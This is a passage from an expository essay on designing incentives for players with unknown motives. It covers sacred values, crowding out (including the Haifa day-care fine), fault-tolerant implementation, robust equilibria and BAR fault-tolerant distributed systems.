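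The effect did not appear when another 579 Iranians answered the same questions about nuclear weapons. But only 75 of them held the weapons programme sacred, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. In the energy experiment, offering money also failed to win over people who did not hold the programme sacred, so $40 billion may have been a weak incentive for anyone. The Iranian results are not an independent replication, because Atran, Ginges and Medin worked on both projects.

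### Are the refusals real?

A player who expects to be paid for cooperating has a reason to exaggerate its objection, and the most extreme exaggeration is to say that no payment would be enough. A player facing a fine has less reason to exaggerate, because a designer who believes the objection may raise the fine, and exaggerating then helps the player only if the designer gives up.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, agree that negotiators often make such claims as a ploy, but they do not think survey respondents are merely posturing. The anger at improved offers supports their view, since someone holding out for more money has no obvious reason to get angrier when offered more. But this evidence is not conclusive, because people may exaggerate their anger in a poll they expect politicians to read.

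Brain activity is harder to fake than what people say. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* measured it in supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba as they decided how much they would sacrifice for various causes. A region involved in deliberate control was less active when the cause was sacred, which is consistent with less weighing of costs and benefits. But the region has many functions, so this is weak evidence about how the supporters were reasoning.

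People may also be sincere and wrong about themselves. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether a regulator should approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. Some held a protected value by the researchers' definition, which in most cases meant saying that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm. When the benefit was certain, the proportion of cases in which people endorsed the wheat was:

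| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Someone who will accept no harm at any price should not accept a risk of it either, yet in 43 percent of these cases people accepted the smallest risk, one in ten million. They might have treated that risk as zero, but this alone does not explain why, in a further experiment, people with protected values became less willing to accept a policy as the number of harmful events rose from 1 to 125.

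These answers are evidence against lexical preferences, but they do not show that the designer could afford to pay for cooperation. If a person accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of violating a value in return for a benefit worth g, then avoiding the violation is worth at most ten million times g to them. That amount is finite, but it may be far more than anyone could pay. If the value the person places on money is bounded, there may be no sufficient payment, an exception Baron and Leshner mention. A designer could offer many small risks in place of one certain violation. A thousand independent risks of one in a thousand add up to a 63 percent chance of at least one violation. But people might stop accepting such offers once they saw the combined risk, and cooperation often cannot be divided up in this way.

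Simple persuasion had less effect. Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 situations, including cutting down an old-growth forest and electing a politician who had made racist remarks. When a student said that no benefit could justify something, the interviewer asked the student to name one that might. Only 10 percent of these answers changed. Baron and Leshner's conclusion that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held" fits the experiments on risk better than this one.

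The evidence on wording is mixed too. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or as a tragic choice. But in the environmental scenarios of *Protected Values*, the way the researchers framed the outcomes affected people with few protected values but not those with strong ones.

*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) makes another sceptical argument, based on scarcity. It points out that most of the evidence comes from low-stakes settings, and argues that people must compromise as the stakes rise because they "can't write blank checks" for every sacred cause. This is convincing for goals that consume resources, because no society can spend everything it has on saving lives and also protect forests. It is less convincing for prohibitions, which a person can honour by not acting. Someone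 who refuses to sign a treaty or work with a rival has to accept any losses that follow, but doesn't need resources to refuse.

People who would not sell a protected value may still give it up for another protected value. In a study of budget cuts, Baron and Leshner showed people pairs of programmes that those same people had said should never lose money. In 66 percent of cases, people did not think it immoral to cut either programme to spare the other. This fits the finding that symbolic concessions soften absolutists' opposition. A designer may do better by offering something people value in the same way than by offering more money.

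Populations as a whole look more flexible than the absolutists within them. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) surveyed representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in 2022, before the war that began the next year. Each person ranked eight possible peace deals and the status quo. From these rankings, the researchers estimated that, on average, both groups would prefer 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, which is close to a concession that Ginges and colleagues had used as a taboo. The deal with the largest gains for both sides combined this recognition with freedom of movement, open access to holy sites and a prisoner exchange.

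However, the statistical model assumes that people make trade-offs, and it estimates averages, so it could not reveal a minority who would refuse one term whatever came with it. A quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw, though some of them might have preferred a deal they did not see. Such a minority may not matter if an agreement needs only majority support, but a single refusal prevents an agreement that needs everyone's consent.

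### Coalition members who refuse a partner

In the three-player majority game, any two players can take the whole of 1 unit, and an outside party has to add 0.5 to keep all three together. Suppose now that player 1 dislikes being in a coalition with player 3 and counts it as a loss of b. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and s₃, no pair has a reason to leave the full coalition when

s₁ − b + s₂ ≥ 1, s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1 and s₂ + s₃ ≥ 1.

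The loss appears only in the first condition, because player 1 escapes player 3 only by leaving with player 2. Adding the conditions shows that the shares must total at least 1.5 + b/2, so the subsidy rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + b/2. When b is 0.4, the subsidy is 0.7, and shares of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 are stable. Once b reaches 1, player 3's share is zero and cannot fall further, so from then on the subsidy must equal b.

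If player 1 will not join player 3 at any share, no subsidy can make the full coalition form, because it contains both of them. The pair of players 1 and 3 cannot form either. Player 2 belongs to both remaining pairs, so players 1 and 3 compete to partner with it. If player 1 offers it 0.9, player 3 can offer 0.95, and the bidding stops only when player 2 has the whole unit. Player 1's refusal therefore leaves players 1 and 3 with nothing, when each could have had 0.5 in the subsidized coalition.

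The refusal also reverses some earlier advice about rules. Requiring unanimity, which previously made the full coalition stable without a subsidy, now means that nobody gets anything. Fining pairs that break away doesn't help either, because player 1 would rather be alone than join player 3. The designer could instead let players 1 and 3 each make a separate contract with player 2, but this would work only if player 1 objects to partnering with player 3 and not to player 3 getting a share.

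## When the incentive changes the preference

In most of the calculations so far, a player's other motives stayed the same when the designer introduced a fine or a reward. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption, and they note that economists usually make it without saying so. They begin with a recollection of Thomas Schelling's from the early 1950s, when he was a young staffer in the Executive Office of the President. Friday meetings that ran late often resumed on Saturday morning, and nobody objected. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. (The staff may have lost their sense of doing something important, but the people who called the meetings may also have wanted to save money.)

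Let t be the net payment for cooperating, whether the player receives it as a reward or avoids it as a fine. The utility of cooperating is then

U = x + t + w(t),

where w(t) is the player's other motive to cooperate, which may now depend on the payment. In the running example, the player cooperates if t + w(t) is above 1, the gain from defecting. Here is that sum for four players who all value cooperating at 2 when nobody pays them:

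| How w changes | t = 0 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.8 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Falls by half of t | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Falls by 1.5 once there is any payment | 2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Falls by three times t until it reaches zero | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |

All four players cooperate without payment. If w falls by half of t, a payment still strengthens the player's reasons to cooperate, but only half as much as the designer expects. If any payment lowers w by 1.5, an offer of 0.4 makes the player defect, and the offer has to exceed 1.5 before the player has more reason to cooperate than it had without one. The player in the last row cooperates when offered 0.4, defects when offered 0.8, and cooperates again when offered anything above 1.

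A large payment succeeds with all of them because w stops falling at zero, after which each extra unit of payment counts in full. A payment above 1 would persuade even an own-payoff maximizer, so it works even if it destroys the other motive. In this game, crowding out can therefore prevent cooperation only if the payment is too small to work by itself or if w falls below zero.

Players who resent an incentive may have a negative w. In 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days. The number of firefighters who called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose to ten times that of the year before, and the commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. Sick days then rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes class this as an anecdote, and some of the firefighters may have treated fifteen days as an allowance to use up.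 But if each unit of payment provokes enough resentment to offset it, no payment will work. The absolutists who grew angrier at a better peace offer may have been such players.

Payments are often too small to work alone because the contract is incomplete. Suppose a player has two tasks, would gain 1 by neglecting either, and values doing each at 2, so it does both. The designer can observe only one task and sets a fine of 2 for neglecting that one. If the fine reduces the value the player places on doing each task by 1.5, to 0.5, the player still does the observed task (2 + 0.5 is more than 1) but neglects the other (0.5 is less than 1).

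### The day-care fine

The best-known case of a fine that backfired comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. This was less than the price of an hour's babysitting. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The average number of late pick-ups per centre each week was:

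| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose gradually over the first few weeks of the fine and then levelled off at about twice its old rate. It stayed there after the fine ended.

One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's staying behind as a favour they should not abuse. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. In the notation above, a fine of 10 shekels removed a w worth more than 10 shekels to some parents.

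Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which the parents are entirely selfish. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not tell whether coming late too often would lead to something serious, such as the owner expelling their child. A parent who then saw the owner impose a small fine could infer that nothing worse would follow. On this account, the fine changed what parents expected to lose by being late, which is part of x, and they had no other motive for it to crowd out. Gneezy and Rustichini could not refute either explanation with their data, so this famous example may not show crowding out.

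The two explanations call for different remedies. If the parents had stopped feeling guilty, the owner would have to get them to see late pickup as a favour again or charge much more. If they had stopped fearing expulsion, the owner could announce that a fifth delay would lead to expulsion. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness in either case.

### The presence of an incentive and its size

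In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. They also offered some of them 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The group offered 0.10 shekels did worse than all the others, including the group that was not offered payment per answer. This suggests that people respond to the presence of an incentive as well as to its size.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes separate the two effects in a formula. In this notation it becomes

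w(t) = w₀(1 + c + mt) when t is above zero, and w(0) = w₀.

Here c is the effect of having any incentive, and m is the effect of each unit of it. Both are negative if the incentive crowds the motive out and positive if it strengthens the motive, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call crowding in. Because w₀ multiplies both, crowding out most reduces the motivation of the players whose motives were strongest. They cite three studies that found this pattern.

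They estimate c and m from an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, in which 192 German students could contribute to a fund that benefited their group. In some treatments the highest contributor won a bonus:

| | No bonus | Low bonus | High bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution that would maximize own payoff | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| Expected if payments and motives add up | 37 | 42 | 62 |
| Average contribution | 37 | 38 | 53 |

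The high bonus raised contributions by 16 units, but it should have raised them by 25. Students who had been giving 12 units more than selfishness required now gave only 3 more. A designer who looked only at the last row would miss this shortfall and conclude that the bonus had worked. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, the presence of a bonus removed 21 percent of the students' extra giving, and crowding out made each further unit of bonus 26 percent less effective. These two figures are rough because they come from a straight line through two points. It is safer to conclude that an incentive can succeed and still crowd out other motives, and that nobody can tell whether it has done so without knowing what selfish players would have done.

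The same method can reveal crowding in. Cardenas had rural Colombians play a game modelled on the shared natural resources they lived off. Without a fine, they took 44 percent less than would have maximized their own payoffs. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less than the amount that would have maximized their payoffs under that fine, and a larger fine made almost no further difference. Cardenas thinks the fine worked by reminding the villagers that their choices affected everyone, and not as an incentive at all.

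### Why a motive might weaken

Players may learn something unwelcome from someone's choice to use an incentive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this "bad news" and cite the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, among others, for the idea. A worker offered a bonus may infer that the task is unpleasant or that the employer expects shirking.

In Fehr and Rockenbach's trust game, an investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. Some investors could threaten to fine a trustee who returned less than a stated amount. For a given amount received, trustees returned less to investors who made the threat and more to those who could have made it but didn't. Only a third of the investors who could threaten a fine chose not to, and they earned 50 percent more than the others. Since trustees responded to this choice, they must have cared about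 what it revealed.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found a similar response to a rule that involved no payment. A principal could require a minimum performance from an agent before the agent chose how much to do. An agent who cared only about its own payoff would do as little as permitted, so the requirement could only make it do more. Most agents did less when the principal imposed the minimum, and most of those who did less said they saw it as a sign of distrust. The effect on the principal's payoff was mixed, because a minimum can force more out of the least willing agents while the willing ones give less.

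Distrust cannot explain every case. Warneken and Tomasello found that children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but helped 40 percent less often after they were rewarded with toys. The children probably did not see the toys as an insult. Many psychologists think rewards can make people feel they are complying rather than acting freely, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call control aversion.

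*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) more directly tests the idea that a fine turns a duty into a purchase. The experimenters paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on their group, they had to pay the partner a low fine, a fine proportional to the extra work, or nothing. The experiment also separately measured how much participants cared about others' payoffs. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the fines made selfish participants more reliable and the others less so.

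In the last treatment, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and people who cared about others became more likely to do the task. Kornhauser and colleagues conclude that these people could think of a payment to the partner as buying their way out of the task, which was harder when the partner received nothing.

This complicates the earlier case for damages. Damages can be smaller than a fine and still deter a spiteful player, but a conscientious player may feel that paying the victim makes up for the harm. A designer who doesn't know which kind of player is more common cannot tell from theory alone who should receive the money.

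Over many years, incentives may also change what people want. In a model by Hwang and Bowles, people copy behaviour that pays well or seems common. A subsidy makes contributing pay better, but it also leads onlookers to suspect that contributors are in it for the money, so civic-minded people seem rarer than they are. Suppose six in ten people are civic-minded and, because of the subsidy, onlookers fail to recognise a fifth of them, so that their apparent share falls by 0.12. If payoffs and popularity count equally, a subsidy of 0.1 is too small to offset that fall, and the civic-minded become fewer. A subsidy of 0.5 would make them more numerous.

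### After the incentive ends

If people treat a duty as a purchase only while it has a price, their old motive should return when the price is removed. The same should be true of people who dislike being controlled. Changed tastes would last much longer, perhaps for life, because people acquire many of their values when young.

Bad news is harder to classify as reversible or lasting. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat it as reversible, but a player that has learned that the designer distrusts it, or is too mild to do more than fine it, will still know this after the fine ends. This is why the selfish parents in Gneezy and Rustichini's model keep coming late. Their lateness could also persist if the fine had moved them from one equilibrium to another. A late parent causes little extra trouble if the teacher is already waiting with another child, so once many parents come late, each has little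 reason to stop.

The day-care parents did not go back to their old habits after the fine was removed. To reconcile this with the idea that parents were paying to be late, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is unsatisfying. Bad news, a new equilibrium or changed tastes would explain the result equally well. The data also cover only four weeks after the fine ended, and parents who asked were told that it had been a trial and that the results were being evaluated, so some may have expected it to return.

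Psychologists have more evidence on what happens after rewards stop, though mostly about interesting tasks rather than cooperation. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for doing a task, finishing it or doing it well reduced people's later willingness to do it by choice by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. Praise and other positive feedback increased that willingness by 0.33 standard deviations.

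### When incentives work as intended

Parents do not always respond to a fine as they did in Haifa. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began charging for late pick-ups at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from an average of about 159 a month to 96. Lateness had already been rare there, at 0.6 percent of pick-ups compared with roughly 5 percent in Haifa, so the parents presumably had a strong norm of punctuality that a fine could have damaged.

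Deschamps and Pénin attribute the fall in lateness to how the town introduced the fine. Parents helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused the staff rather than by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Either of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations could account for the difference, since the town kept both the sense of obligation and the threat of something worse. The town introduced all these measures together, so we cannot tell which of them reduced lateness.

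Of the fifty experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed, 31 percent showed some crowding in. For example, players who pay out of their own earnings to fine free riders can strengthen a group's norm of cooperation. Crowding out was more common, but the experiments were games about sharing and contributing, where players have social motives that incentives can weaken. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that this makes it hard to say how common crowding out is in the wider economy.

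Later work has generally been more favourable to incentives. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that they often increase helpful behaviour at a reasonable cost, although people may do fewer other good deeds. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) describes the earlier evidence on paying landowners and farmers for conservation as mixed, with particular concern about what happens when the payments end.

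*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis of forty years of research, found that incentives better predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. Intrinsic motivation also mattered less when pay depended directly on performance. Crowding out is therefore a greater concern for a designer who can count acts of cooperation but not judge their quality than for one who can observe both.

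### What the designer needs to know

Payments and other motives add up only if w is the same with the incentive as without it. A designer who has already chosen a fine t needs only a weaker condition, that t + w(t) exceeds the gain from defecting. If the fine would deter someone who cares only about their own payoff, the designer needs to know only that it will not provoke resentment and that it covers every kind of defection that matters.

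A designer relying on a smaller fine has to know how much the players cooperate without it, and how much of that cooperation self-interest already explains. The designer would need to try fines of at least two sizes, because trying only one will not separate the effect of having a fine from the effect of its size. The results may also depend on who imposes the fine, what reason they give and who gets the money. Trying the fine on a few groups, and leaving others alone for comparison, is safer than trying it on everyone, because the players' old motives may not return when the trial ends.

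## Mechanisms for players whose preferences are unknown

A designer can learn how players respond to a fine by trying it on a few groups, but sometimes has to fix the rules before seeing anyone play. It can still guarantee cooperation if it can limit how strongly anyone might prefer to defect. In the running example, defecting brings a player 1 more x than cooperating before any fine. Suppose the player's other motives can favour defecting by at most W, in the same units. Then Δw is never below −W, and the earlier condition for cooperating, f > 1 − Δw, holds for every such player if

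f > 1 + W.

With W = 2, any fine above 3 is enough. The designer does not need to know what the motives are or which players have them. Such a fine works on a spiteful player with s = 2/3, for whom 3s = 2, and on a player who has promised someone to defect and values keeping that promise at 2. W must remain an upper limit once the fine is in force, because a player who resents the fine may have more reason to defect than before. No such limit exists for a player with a lexical preference against cooperating.

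Players cannot pay more than they own, so the designer often cannot collect more than some amount F. Economists call this limited liability. The guarantee then holds only for values of W below F − 1, or below 3 if F is 4. If the designer catches only half of all defectors, the average fine is at most F/2, and the guarantee holds only for values of W below F/2 − 1, or below 1 if F is 4.

Guarding against motives that most players lack can also drive away players who would have cooperated. Suppose the designer catches every defector but also fines one cooperator in ten by mistake. Defecting then costs only 0.9f more in fines than cooperating, so f has to exceed (1 + W)/0.9, and each cooperator loses 0.1f on average. Covering a W of 17 therefore takes a fine above 20. At 20, a cooperator already loses 2 on average and keeps 1, the same as under mutual defection. A higher fine drives away players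 who care only about their own payoffs, though a fine of 1.2 would have persuaded them to cooperate. Large deposits can also exclude such players, since one who owns only 2 cannot pay a deposit of more than 3, even if a much smaller fine would have secured its cooperation.

A designer that can only pay rewards must offer every cooperator more than 1 + W, because it cannot tell who would accept less. With W = 2, mutual cooperation costs it more than 6 in total, three times what two own-payoff maximizers would require.

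### When a few players do not respond

A designer can try to limit the damage done by players who ignore the fine, instead of making it large enough to deter everybody. Ordinary equilibria don't provide this protection. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a group of agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and no group of agents could gain by leaving together. But even one departure leaves the rest with nothing. If there are 100 agents and each is independently 99 percent likely to stay, an agent who stays has only a 37 percent chance that the other 99 will too. Its expected payoff from staying is 0.74, less than the 1 it would get by leaving.

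Some large games are less fragile. *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) cites a result by Gradwohl and Reingold that in certain large games, an honest player's payoff barely changes as long as the number of faulty players is below a threshold.

Players may behave unexpectedly because they make mistakes or because they want something the designer did not consider. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) gives the example of an Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. Eliaz assumes that Israeli Arabs preferred Barak, yet many did not vote, which in effect helped Sharon. They wanted to show that they could punish a politician who had mistreated them, and the ballot did not offer that outcome. Unexpected preferences can also favour cooperation. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, users could download files whether or not they shared any, and sharing used bandwidth and risked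 a lawsuit. Almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of the responses. Halpern suggests that these people may have enjoyed providing music to everyone else.

### Fault-tolerant implementation

Eliaz assumes that at most k of the n players are faulty, meaning that they may do anything, and that neither the designer nor the other players know who they are. In his equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply whatever the faulty players do and whoever they are, provided that the rest play their equilibrium actions. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when k = 0. The condition gets stricter as k rises, and at k = n − 1 each action must be at least weakly dominant.

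Even when the other players respond well to faulty ones, the result can be bad. In a second-price auction, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but a single faulty bidder who bids too much can still take the item from the person who values it most. Eliaz therefore also requires the mechanism to produce a result the designer wants even after any k players depart from the equilibrium. *Safe implementation* (2025) notes that research on mechanisms has largely ignored what happens when play departs from the predicted behaviour, and lists Eliaz's work among a few exceptions.

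One of his mechanisms awards a prize, such as an apartment. The designer wants it to go to the person who values it most. The players know who that is, but the designer does not. Each player would like the prize, and otherwise wants the person who values it most to have it. They would rather nobody got it than see it go to anyone else. Suppose there are five players, Ann values the prize most, and the designer wants to tolerate one faulty player. Each player names a recipient. If at least four agree, that person gets the prize. If exactly three agree, their choice still wins unless the other two both name the same person and that person is neither of them. (A further rule covers wider disagreement.)

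In equilibrium, everyone names Ann. If Dan or Eve or both are faulty, the results are:

| Votes that differ from "Ann" | Who gets the prize |
|---|---|
| Dan names Ben | Ann |
| Dan names Ben, Eve names Cal | Ann |
| Dan and Eve both name Dan | Ann |
| Dan and Eve both name Ben | Ben |

One faulty player cannot change the result, but two can if they agree on an outsider. A responsive player also cannot exploit a faulty one. If Dan names Ben and Ben votes for himself too, Ben becomes one of the two dissenters and cannot receive the prize. Eve could give Ben the prize by joining Dan, but she would rather Ann had it.

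A simple majority vote would still give the right result after two stray votes, but it would allow bad equilibria. Eliaz lets two dissenters overrule three players to prevent these. Suppose everyone names Ben by mistake. Under majority rule, no two players could change the result, so nobody would have a reason to switch even if one other player might be faulty. Under Eliaz's rule, Eve has a reason to name Ann if she thinks Dan might do the same, so everyone naming Ben is not an equilibrium in his sense.

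It is still a Nash equilibrium, because one player switching to Ann alone changes nothing. A mechanism built to tolerate one faulty player can therefore select the wrong winner when the players are sure that none of them is faulty. Eliaz acknowledges that his results are sensitive to k in this way. He suggests that players will tend to avoid the bad equilibria, because sustaining one requires them to know what the others believe about the faulty players. This is plausible when people have real doubts about each other, but no theorem supports it.

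Eliaz proves that a designer can build a mechanism that tolerates up to k faulty players if there are at least three players, k is below n/2 − 1, and the designer's aim meets two conditions. A mechanism therefore needs five players to tolerate one faulty player, and with 100 players it can tolerate up to 48. The first condition, no veto power, is that the designer must accept any outcome that all but one of the players like best. The second, k-monotonicity, applies when a change in preferences makes an outcome no longer acceptable. There must then be an alternative that at least k + 1 players had liked no better than the old outcome, and at least one of them must now prefer it. A group of k + 1 contains at least one player who is not faulty, so the mechanism can let such a group challenge the majority. If the majority was telling the truth, nobody in the group gains from the challenge.

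These conditions rule out some reasonable aims. For example, an ordinary mechanism can give one particular person whatever that person likes best, but a mechanism that tolerates even one faulty player cannot, because the faulty player might be that person.

The guarantee is also narrower than it looks when the designer does not know what players want. In the basic model, the players know each other's preferences, and the faulty ones fail to act on theirs or secretly want to spoil the result. Eliaz extends his results to a minority whose preferences nobody else knows, but he assumes that all the other players have identical preferences, which the designer need not know.

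### Coalitions and unknown utilities

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, distinguish groups that deviate for gain from players with unknown aims. A set of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating together. It is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make any of the others worse off by deviating. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium has both properties, and the coalition cannot gain even with the t players' help. The designer understands the preferences of the k players, while the t players have "unexpected" utilities. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust.

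In the running example, the fine of 2 makes cooperating dominant but does not make mutual cooperation immune to even one unresponsive player, because a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 instead of 3. Damages of 3 do, because a cooperator then gets 3 whatever the partner does. But the designer must be able to collect the damages from a player whose preferences it does not know, so limited liability matters here too.

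Halpern points out that, apart from Nash equilibria, robust equilibria are not guaranteed to exist. They are easier to find when the players can use a trusted mediator. For example, suppose some soldiers have to agree on whether to attack or retreat, and a few of them may be traitors. A loyal general can give the order to a mediator, who can pass it on to everyone else. Without the mediator, a traitor could tell some soldiers to attack and others to retreat.

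Much of this research asks when players can replace the mediator by talking among themselves. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, give the number of players required:

| What the players have | Number of players must exceed | Minimum for k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Private messages, known utilities and a way to punish | 2k + 3t | 6 |
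| A way to broadcast to everyone | 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography | k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and verified public keys | k + t | 3 |

In the last three rows, the players can only approximate the mediator, so someone may gain a small amount by deviating. The thresholds are for the worst case, and some games need fewer players. The thresholds also assume that the players already have a robust equilibrium with the mediator, so having seven players is not enough to secure cooperation.

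The method in the first row is the most useful to a designer who does not know what players want, because it does not require knowing their utilities. Six players need a threat that would leave every deviator worse off, and finding one requires knowing what deviators would dislike.

Secret sharing shows why the number is seven. Each of seven players holds one point on a quadratic curve, and the secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Any three points determine the curve. Suppose one player wants to learn the secret without the others and another has unknown aims. Together they have only two points, too few to work out the secret. If both send false points, five true points remain. Any other quadratic meets the true curve at most twice, so it can pass through at most two true points and the two false ones, four in all. The players can therefore identify the true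 curve as the only one that fits five points. With six players, there would be only four true points, and a false curve could also fit four. With seven players and three liars, a false curve could fit five points and the true one only four.

This protection requires almost no assumption about preferences, except that the players who follow the method do not prefer ignorance. Two players who share a secret are too few to have this protection, so Abraham and colleagues use a different method for them. A mediator hands out new shares every round, and these contain the secret with probability α. The players cannot tell whether they do until they have exchanged them, and the game ends if anyone withholds a share.

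Suppose a player gets 3 if both learn the secret, 4 if it alone does and 1 if neither does. Withholding yields 4α + (1 − α) on average, which is no better than 3 as long as α is at most 2/3. If the player might place up to W of extra value on the other's ignorance, α can be at most 2/(3 + W). With W = 2 the limit is 0.4, and the players need an average of 2.5 rounds instead of 1.5. The designer handles its uncertainty by using more rounds rather than larger fines, and needs no power to fine anyone. As with the fine, the method fails if W has no limit.

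Unresponsive players can also lie about facts that only they know. If seven people compute their median income, even a perfect mediator cannot stop one of them from giving a false figure. Abraham and colleagues therefore assume that the players will accept an answer close to the true one, which is reasonable for a median but less reasonable for a decision that depends on one person's information.

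### Selfish, altruistic and Byzantine participants

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, whether because of a fault or out of malice. Traditional fault-tolerance methods work only if the fraction of Byzantine participants stays below some limit. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) argue in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* that these methods are no use when every participant might gain by cheating, since selfishness alone could push the number of faults over the limit. Methods that assume everyone is selfish may fail if even one machine is broken.

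Aiyer and colleagues divide participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational, the three classes whose initials name the BAR model. Altruistic participants follow the rules even when doing so is against their interests, and rational ones follow them only if doing so serves a known utility function. The Byzantine class includes machines that are "optimizing for an unknown utility function", such as one that values harm to others. The designer can therefore use incentives for participants whose preferences it understands and reserve the system's limited fault tolerance for those whose preferences it does not. In a system of n participants, up to (n − 2)/3 could be Byzantine and any number could be rational, so the design did not rely on anyone being altruistic.

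The system let people back up their files on each other's computers. Participants signed their promises, so a computer that promised to store a file and later returned the wrong data had given others proof that it broke its promise. Missing messages were harder to punish, because an outsider could not tell whether a computer had failed to send a message or its accuser was lying. The designers let participants refuse service to anyone who failed to send an expected message, and impose extra work on anyone who replied late. Where a participant could choose between two messages, they adjusted the resources each message required so that nobody would gain by sending the wrong one.

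A prototype could back up 100 megabytes to ten computers in under four minutes and guarantee recovery if three of them failed. This tolerance required spare copies and restricted membership. If anyone could join under any number of names, one hostile person could cause more failures than the system could tolerate. Aiyer and colleagues therefore designed it for groups in which a trusted authority could check identities, such as 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory. This restriction also excludes strangers who would have cooperated.

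The limit on Byzantine participants is an assumption, just as W was, and it is most likely to hold when their reasons for misbehaving are unrelated. A system of 30 co-workers can tolerate nine Byzantine ones. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being Byzantine, the chance of having ten or more is about one in 2,000. But if all 30 run the same program, and it has a 10 percent chance of being faulty, the chance of exceeding the limit is one in ten. Shared motives have the same effect, as in Eliaz's election, where the people who stayed at home had a common grievance. The model also assumes that rational participants do not collude. Any who collude are counted as Byzantine, so a profitable conspiracy could reach the limit by itself.

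### Asking players what they want

A designer could instead ask the players about their wider preferences and adjust the incentives to fit. In mechanism design, a player's type is its private information, so in principle it can include envy, loyalties and objections as well as the value of a good. But players who expect to be paid for cooperating have a reason to exaggerate their objections, and fines can tempt them to understate them. Suppose the designer sets each player's fine just above 1 plus the loss the player says it would suffer by acting against its objections. A player whose true loss from cooperating is 2 can report a loss of zero, face a fine of just over 1, and defect.

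Honest answers are sometimes possible if players have to pay for their influence. Suppose a licence is worth 10 to firm A and 7 to firm B, and B would also count it as a loss of 5 if A won. Winning is then worth 12 to B compared with losing. The designer can ask each firm how much better winning would be than losing, give the licence to the one with the higher figure, and charge it the other's figure. B wins and pays 10. Neither firm could do better by lying, for the same reason that bidders are honest in an ordinary second-price auction. (If B also minded how much money A kept, it would have the spiteful bidder's reason to exaggerate when it expected to lose.)

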